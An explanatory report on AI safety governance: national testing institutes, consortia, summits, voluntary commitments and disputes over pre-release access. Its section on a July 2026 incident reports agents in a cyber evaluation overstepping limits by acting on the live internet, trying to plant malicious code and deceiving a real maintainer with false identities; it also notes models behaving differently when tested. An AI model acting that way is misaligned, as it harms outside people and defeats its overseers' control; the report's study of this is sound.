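# How governments and AI companies coordinate on AI safety through national bodies, summits and voluntary commitments

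## What are these forums, and why do they exist?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have set up a range of bodies, meetings and written agreements to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. They include public laboratories that test models, an international network of these laboratories, meetings of ministers and chief executives, and lists of promises that companies sign. Hardly any of this has legal force. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review advised by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legally required. Much of the debate about these forums is over whether they lead to laws or take the place of them.

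### The terms

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and answer chemistry questions, while a narrow one can only do a task such as playing chess or ranking search results. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains the promises that sixteen companies made at a summit in South Korea (the Seoul commitments). It defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore drop out of the definition when better ones appear, without becoming any less dangerous.

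An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. For example, a tester may ask whether a model can find flaws in software, whether it misleads users without being asked to, and whether an attacker can persuade it to ignore its safeguards. Some evaluations use a fixed set of tasks with a score at the end. In others, known as red-teaming, people act as attackers and adapt to the model they are testing. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or time. Testing by an outside body before the company releases the model is usually called pre-deployment testing.

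A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model reaches them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found the same basic structure in each one it studied. The company names thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and promises to test whether a model is getting close to them. If a model is, the company tightens its limits on use and its protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a "High" level, which called for safeguards and security controls, and a "Critical" level, at which the company would halt further development until its protections met a stricter standard. The company writes the framework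 and, unless a law provides otherwise, also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues know of no established way for outsiders to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public written promise that a company is not legally required to make and that carries no legal penalty if broken. Typically, a government convenes several companies to sign the same text. Seven companies did so at the White House in July 2023 and eight more in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test products before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. In the Seoul commitments, signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.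 But they set those thresholds themselves, and they may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. The consequences of breaking a commitment are embarrassment, the loss of a customer's or government's trust, and possible attention from legislators.

A **declaration** is the corresponding document for governments. InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, defines it as a formal, non-binding statement of aspirations that a meeting issues, usually through high-level representatives. The Department of Justice Canada contrasts it with a treaty, a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States do not ratify a declaration, though it may carry political or moral weight. For example, governments issued the non-binding Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023, which recorded that they saw particular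 risks at the frontier of AI.

A **technical standard** sets out an agreed way of doing or measuring something. The formal definition in *Consumers and Standards*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires that the document rest on consensus and that a recognised body, such as ISO, approve it. A company's private policy would meet neither requirement. *What are Standards?*, a guide from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), explains that compliance is optional unless a law, regulation or contract demands it. The guide also acknowledges that, because of the need for consensus, the final text may lack the clarity or detail that some participants wanted.

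A **law** is the only one of these instruments that a legislature writes and that officials and courts can enforce against a company that never agreed to it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, for example, on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. The categories can therefore overlap, since the company still writes the detailed rules and the state punishes it for breaking them. The European Union combines them differently, letting companies choose whether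 to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help them comply with an act that binds them whether or not they sign.

### Five kinds of forum

Different forums produce these documents, and few of them produce more than one or two kinds.

| Kind of forum | Example | Who sits in it | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Government researchers and engineers | Evaluations, research and testing software |
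| National consortium | The NIST AI Consortium in the United States | Organisations with relevant technical skills, which a government agency convenes | Joint work on measuring and evaluating AI |
| Network of institutes | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) | Institutes from nine countries and the European Union | Guidance on how to test models |
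| Summit | The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 | Governments, with companies alongside | Declarations by governments and promises by companies |
| General intergovernmental body | The United Nations | Member states, with a scientific panel on AI | Reports and recommendations |

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the oldest of the national institutes. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by its own account, has more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot legally force a company to hand over a model and depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

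The American consortium belongs to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The consortium's aims are broader than safety. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists several, including an evaluation system for AI, investment in AI-enabled science and wider use of American AI technology.

The Network dates from November 2024. The AI Security Institute lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first guidance document, which is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the company that built the model. It covers topics including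 capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do and not just what it does by default. Without such guidance, two institutes can get different results for the same model simply because they tested it differently.

All three bodies once had "safety" in their names. UK AISI began as the AI Safety Institute, the American group as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and the Network as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the Network's new name as part of a shift in focus to measurement, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

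For a day or two at a time, summits bring in people who can commit a country or a company. At Seoul, besides the company promises, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The general bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, handle AI alongside many other issues. The UN recently added a scientific panel on AI, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the think tank IAPS proposed that the Network would contribute technical expertise and quicker procedures, while the summits and the UN would contribute legitimacy and wider membership.

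### Three problems of coordination

AI companies know more about their models than governments do. A developer knows what data went into a model, what went wrong during development and how the model scored on internal tests, and much of this stays private. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of this secrecy has legitimate grounds, such as intellectual property and security, but note that it can also hide bad practice. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce this knowledge, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and companies also hold internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Governments set up national institutes to narrow this gap by giving their staff direct access to the models.

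Access alone does not close the information gap between governments and AI companies, because the companies' own knowledge is incomplete. Developers cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Researchers still need to develop methods for finding out some of what governments want to know, which is one reason for institutes to do their own research and pool the results.

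Competition is the second problem. Suppose two companies each have a model nearly ready and would like another month of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Both may prefer to wait together, since neither would then lose ground, but still release early because neither can count on the other to wait. Economists and AI researchers call the resulting slide in standards a race to the bottom. A joint promise is supposed to stop it by assuring each company that its rivals will be cautious too.

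A joint promise reassures each signatory only to the extent that it can see what the others are doing, and the Seoul text is weak on this point. It commits companies to be open about how they carry out their promises, but exempts disclosures that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. The company holding the information is best placed to invoke the exemption. A joint promise also doesn't bind a rival that never signed. Even if every company signed and complied, a company that weighed only its own losses would spend too little on preventing harm, because many of the harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

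The third problem is that AI risks cross borders, but most laws apply only within one country. About 65% of the notable AI models produced in 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Most governments therefore face models that foreign companies trained under foreign rules. Firms may leave a country that legislates alone for one with laxer rules, and separate laws in many countries may split the market with incompatible requirements. Governments also face a version of the companies' dilemma, since a country that slows its own developers may worry that other countries won't slow theirs. But international agreement takes long negotiation among states with different values, and it limits each country's freedom to experiment with rules that suit it. Even among people who accept that the problem is real, it remains an open question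 how much coordination is worthwhile.

### The dispute over voluntary rules

The first argument for voluntary forums is that they can act faster than legislatures. The best models improve from month to month, whereas a major statute usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Bengio and colleagues give an example of how rules can fall behind. Some rules sort models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then found that they could make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while answering, which a threshold on training does not catch. A company can revise a safety framework, and an institute a testing guide, much sooner than a parliament can amend an act. Supporters add that the people who draft such texts have worked with the models and know which measures are practicable. Without that knowledge, acting early on thin evidence could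 lock in a useless rule. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions unanswered.

Critics reply that voluntary commitments give companies more time and make legislators feel less urgency. Some evidence supports this worry. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give UK AISI that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government the next month when it would push for mandatory commitments, the government answered that the new voluntary agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).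 In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball likewise read the 2026 accord as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

The other complaint is that companies end up setting their own terms, sometimes out of public view. In August 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration would show its scheme for vetting models before release only to selected companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish it. One can object to this secrecy without objecting to voluntary rules, since they can be made public, as the Seoul commitments were.

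The value of these forums depends heavily on whether voluntary commitments lead to legislation or replace it, and the record so far is inconclusive. In California, a voluntary promise seems to have become a legal duty, since the state required safety frameworks by law sixteen months after companies had promised them in Seoul. The federal government has gone from one set of voluntary commitments in 2023 to another in 2026, so there they may be replacing legislation. The forums' value also depends on whether companies do what they promised. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found companies had fulfilled earlier commitments unevenly, and they consider the evidence on the newer ones thin.

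### Timeline

- **July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **November 2023:** Bletchley Park summit; the United Kingdom founds UK AISI.
- **May 2024:** Seoul summit; sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments.
- **November 2024:** National institutes form the Network.
- **February 2025:** Paris summit.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **December 2025:** The Network adopts its present name.
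- **February 2026:** India AI Impact Summit.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
- **December 2026:** First deadlines under the accord; the United Kingdom is about to take over the G20 presidency.

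## How do national AI safety institutes get to test companies' models?

In Britain and the United States, a national institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees, so UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have negotiated with each company separately. DSIT (2026), then UK AISI's parent department, reported in July 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But UK AISI's access proved fragile in September, when the White House asked two American companies to withhold their new models from it.

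### The two institutes

In February 2025, fifteen months after founding UK AISI, the British government changed the "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to commit cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The United Kingdom and the United States had just refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and there was already some controversy over whether the British government was losing interest in safety.

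The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) housed the institute until the summer of 2026, and the institute's website still names that department. The government has since abolished DSIT. Responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who helped set up the institute, has been its director since August. He replaced an interim director who went back to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

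The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year in funding. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2023 and placed in NIST. NIST (2025) reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It now has a third name, which appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The second renaming probably dates from around September 2026, since NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* by 30 September. "Super intelligence" normally means AI that far surpasses human ability, but here it seems to be a new label for the same products. In 2025 the centre's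 task was to help harness and secure "commercial AI systems", and the current text uses "commercial SI systems" instead.

CAISI's size is harder to judge because NIST's description of the centre gives neither a budget nor a headcount. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, thinks UK AISI has more overall capacity. But evaluators from other government agencies may join CAISI's tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials, regularly gives it feedback on AI and national security.

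The two bodies also have different purposes. UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments about risk. CAISI tests for risk too, but NIST asks it to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

### Which companies have agreed to testing

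CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with those three companies followed on 5 May 2026. UK AISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Microsoft announced a partnership with UK AISI alongside its CAISI agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

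| Company | Agreement with CAISI | Agreement with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | By the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | By the end of 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | By the end of 2025, including a research memorandum |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 | Not among the 2025 agreements |
| Cohere | Not among the 2024 or 2026 agreements | By the end of 2025 |

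The public descriptions of these agreements are brief. NIST says its agreements let the government evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research with the companies. They also support information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and allow testing in classified environments. According to NIST, the agreements were written to be flexible so that the parties could respond to advances in AI.

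NIST's announcement does not specify how long before release a company must provide a model, how much time the testers get, or what happens if a company declines. A team with three days can run a set of standard tasks, but it may not have time to work out why a model failed them or whether better tools would have let it succeed. Without the full agreements, an outsider cannot tell how much work "pre-deployment testing" involves.

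### What happens in a test

The company first gives the institute access to the model, often to a version that customers never see. Companies normally sell a model with safeguards, such as training that makes it refuse dangerous requests and separate filters, called classifiers, that block them. With these in place, a tester who asks for help with a cyber attack may learn only that the safeguards work. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and UK AISI can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers. Testers can then measure what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards. Trying to break the safeguards is a separate exercise.

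The institutes then choose which dangers to test for. NIST directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The AI Security Institute also studies whether models behave as their developers intend, whether people could keep control of a model that did not, whether models can copy themselves or do AI research unaided, and how they might influence people's opinions. These more speculative subjects are also harder to test, because there is no agreed task that a model passes or fails.

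UK AISI tests models' cyber abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built to resemble real ones. Testers connect the model to software tools so that it can work as an agent, taking actions and responding to the results without a person directing each step. They give it a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and record how far it gets. They run the exercise several times because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

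The institute then reports its findings to the company. OpenAI has described the findings it received from the two institutes, which tested ChatGPT's abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other areas. According to CyberScoop, the work with NIST uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI has since extended the partnership to testing its AI agents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models.

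The company decides what to do with the findings. It can repair a flaw, strengthen a filter, postpone the release or go ahead unchanged. Neither institute issues a licence, and a bad result does not block a launch. Companies are most likely to act on a specific vulnerability, since they can usually fix it quickly and have their own reasons to do so. A finding that the model is too capable in some dangerous field is harder to act on, because the company may have to delay or restrict a product it wants to sell.

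In the last step, institutes publish some of their results. Some of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations were of advanced models that were still unreleased when NIST gave that figure. UK AISI publishes results for certain models and combines others in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. Secrecy is reasonable where a result would help an attacker, but it also keeps the public from knowing how often companies released models despite an institute's warning.

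### Two published examples

In April 2026 UK AISI published its test of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. One of the test's cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of ten attempts. The institute tested a newer version the following month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this version completed the range in six of ten attempts, and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

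The rise from three successes to six in ten attempts is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models would differ by three or more about one time in four by chance. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence. A single test before release may not be enough, because developers keep changing their models. In this case, UK AISI had a different version to test within a month.

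In the second example, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks on turning software flaws into working attacks. Leading American models became able to run any code on the target in 20 of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

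Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models on average in this test, but its single success matters because an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to work. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back, so governments have a particular reason to want test results before the weights are released.

### The incident of July 2026

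On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a single evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts at challenges on two cyber ranges. The institute found that in 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

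The behaviour occurred in 10 of the 122 runs overall, but in nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. The Mythos 5 rate is still not a clean estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages and usable accounts behind, and later agents found and used them.

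The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and had not told the agents to stay away from outside systems or people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible by the intended route, but agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs. The institute could not establish when, or to what extent, the agents treated the situation as real.

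UK AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. General network monitoring eventually detected them. Nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

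The details of UK AISI's incident make a publicity stunt seem unlikely, although Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether it and similar incidents at the companies were meant to advertise how powerful the models were. The institute published a list of its own mistakes and said GitHub, which hosted the software project, had confirmed that the agents broke its terms of service. Scientific American reported that the institute considered this its clearest example yet of an agent deceiving a real person without being told to, which is a narrower claim than saying that such agents are at large.

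The incident has changed how UK AISI tests models. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and the institute is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also checking that tasks can be solved as intended and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It planned an independent review by METR, the evaluation organisation. In the United States, NIST has since issued key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models.

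In state testing generally, the conditions that make a test informative also make it dangerous. A capable model with its filters off and internet access shows more of what an attacker could do with it, but it is also riskier than the product on sale. Tighter controls reduce that risk but make the test somewhat less realistic. A government that asks companies for unprotected models now also has to show that it can contain them.

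### When access fails

UK AISI had trouble getting access to models from the beginning. Three of the four companies that had promised it access at Bletchley were slow to provide it. In 2026 the trouble came mainly from the US government. In June it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

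On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. But in public, a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

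Politico reported a likely explanation on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models released two days earlier, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

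The official's account is consistent with UK AISI's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra if American testers had gone first. On that reading, the White House wanted American testers to have priority but did not object to British testing. But there is little time for testing before release, and an institute that must wait its turn may get the model only after the public does, when its test can no longer inform the company's decision to release the model.

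The administration dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, citing a Telegraph report from the day before. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between an earlier newspaper report and the news of the reversal. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before that earlier report, so the disruption lasted longer than 17 days.

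UK AISI therefore needs the company's goodwill and, in effect, the permission of the company's government. A British law requiring tests would only partly remove this dependence. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in the United Kingdom, but it could not exempt an American company from American export controls, and the company might launch elsewhere first.

CAISI is in a stronger position, although its agreements are voluntary too. IT Pro reported that Anthropic offered the American government wider early access and tighter safeguards to resolve the dispute over the June export restrictions. Anthropic had just lost its foreign customers by government order, so it was not entirely free to refuse access. CAISI also has an arrangement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. That gives companies a commercial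 reason to cooperate.

### Knowledge and independence

The case for staying close to the companies is that they know where the problems are. A developer can tell a tester which safeguard it trusts least or which odd result it could not explain. An inspector with a legal order may receive only the documents the order names. The AI Security Institute makes a similar argument, saying that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches and let it support their safety decisions. It also recruits from the industry. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

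There is some evidence that this works. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards were improving and that the institute was working with companies to strengthen them, although its testers could still get round the protections of every system they tried. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the institute, since companies have commercial reasons to improve their safeguards anyway and the government is judging its own programme. The vulnerabilities that testers found and reported are stronger evidence, because each is a specific flaw that the company had missed.

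Critics argue that institutes have a reason to go easy on companies whose permission they need for future tests. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 episode that a body relying on volunteered models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A related concern is that staff who have worked at a company, or may want to, could share its assumptions about which risks matter. CAISI also has conflicting roles, because it evaluates the industry's products while serving as the industry's main point of contact in government and defending American technology against foreign rules.

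CAISI's director, Chris Fall, described its work in May as "independent, rigorous measurement science" and presented the company agreements as a way to do more of it, but NIST's announcement mentions no mechanism, such as a duty to publish, that would protect the centre's independence. UK AISI's conduct is better evidence of independence. In its incident report, it named the models of two companies on which it depends and described their behaviour in unflattering detail. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks, though the evidence points more to the White House's policy of testing first than to retaliation. Published work cannot settle critics' main worry, which is what an institute decides not to publish.

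Others doubt that early access will last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more hopeful about the institute but also want it to depend less on unreleased models. They suggest that it use Inspect, its free evaluation software, to help build a British industry of independent testers, and that it lead research into subjects such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents.

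The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models with published weights without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. It found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI permanently lost early access to closed models, it could still test open ones to estimate what the leading models could do about half a year earlier, but that would be too late to affect their release.

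## How do countries bring companies, researchers and officials into one body?

A testing agreement connects one institute with one company, leaving out the hospitals, banks and manufacturers that use AI and the universities that study it. Several countries have therefore set up larger bodies in which many organisations write guidelines, build test software and draft standards together. The American one has more than 280 members, while South Korea's began with 24. NIST runs the American consortium, whereas in Singapore a privileged class of members holds all the votes on the governing committee.

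| Body | Members | What members sign | Who leads | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium, United States | More than 280 organisations | A research contract | NIST | Members contribute expertise, products, data or models |
| AI Safety Consortium, South Korea | 24 at its founding | A memorandum of understanding | The national institute, with policy direction from the government | Members offer contributions; the institute belongs to a public research centre |
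| Japan AI Safety Institute and its working groups | 13 ministries and agencies, five research bodies, and more than 30 organisations in the working groups | Partnership agreements, in the case of the research bodies | A steering committee, with companies or research bodies leading some groups | A public agency houses the secretariat |
| AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Premier and general members | A membership agreement | A committee of premier members, who elect its chair | A government authority owns the foundation |

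### Joining and paying

NIST invited organisations to join its consortium in November 2023 and had received over 600 letters of interest by mid-January, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium started with about 200 members and later grew, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The first member list (NIST, 2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and, provisionally, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation.

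Each member of NIST's AI consortium signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the contract must name everyone who takes part on the member's behalf, even temporarily, and NIST screens every applicant. Individuals cannot join, but foreign organisations can. The consortium reopened to new applications in May 2026 after a pause. NIST (2026) expects to review applications about twice a year and accepts suitable organisations first come, first served. This method is simple to administer, but it does nothing to balance the companies that sell AI against the unions, researchers and customers who may disagree with them.

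South Korea formed a smaller group with a looser agreement. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum of understanding at the opening of the country's national institute in November 2024. They included the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms company KT and Seoul National University. Such memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate and create few enforceable duties. The institute's director said in Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* that each member presented what it could contribute.

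In Japan, the Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies, from the police to the health ministry, agree on policy and pass it to the Japan AI Safety Institute. Five public research organisations have signed partnership agreements with the institute. Companies mostly take part through its working groups, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, and the government has decided to roughly double that number. The institute estimates that CAISI had about 60 staff and UK AISI about 200.

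Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company that develops software for testing AI. Any organisation may apply to join as a premier or general member. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's telecoms and media regulator, owns all of it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*.

Membership fees are another way to finance such a body. New Zealand's AI Forum, a general AI association rather than a safety body, charges NZ$17,500 a year to companies with revenues above NZ$75 million and NZ$9,000 to large ministries and universities. The Asian bodies rely more on the state. South Korea's institute is part of ETRI, a public electronics research centre, and Japan's secretariat sits in IPA, a public agency for information technology. But members everywhere contribute staff time, which a company the size of Amazon can spare more easily than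 a small research group can.

### Who decides

Singapore has the most explicit voting rules. Under the AI Verify Foundation's charter, each premier member appoints one representative to the governing committee, and these representatives elect the chair. The chair may appoint other people, but neither they nor general members can vote. The committee needs two-thirds of the premier representatives present to make decisions, which it takes by simple majority. With nine premier members, for example, six would make a quorum and four could carry a decision. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it chooses otherwise.

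This arrangement gives premier members a good deal of influence over which testing tools the foundation builds, but they do not control the foundation. IMDA owns it, and the charter denies premier members the legal rights of company members. The foundation also releases its code under an open-source licence, so anyone can inspect the software, change it and publish a rival version. Outsiders cannot, however, see which proposals the committee turned down.

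In Japan, the institute's steering committee oversees the Business Demonstration Working Group, which dates from March 2025 and has four sub-groups. Japan AI Safety Institute lists the ministries and research bodies as observers, with Mitsubishi Research Institute, a private think tank, as secretariat. The sub-groups have quite different leaders:

- **Healthcare:** Ubie, a start-up that sells an AI system for questioning patients about their symptoms, leads this group, according to 井上 and 風間 (2025), in *ヘルスケアSWGの紹介*.
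- **Robotics:** AIST, a public research institute, leads a group that includes Hitachi, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Fujitsu and Panasonic, as 中坊 (2026), in *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*, describes.
- **Conformity assessment:** This group studies how an outside body could certify that an AI system meets a standard. Its plan, in 髙村 (2025), in *適合性評価SWGの紹介*, was to begin with experts from accreditation and standards bodies, and to bring in certifiers, test laboratories and the organisations they would inspect a year later.
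- **Data quality:** This group works across industries on the data that AI systems learn from and use.

The conformity group took a sensible precaution by starting without certifiers or the companies they inspect, so that it could settle some principles before they joined. Both have a stake in the rules, because certifiers earn money from certification and the companies would prefer it to be cheap. The healthcare group, by contrast, put a company that sells medical AI in charge from the beginning.

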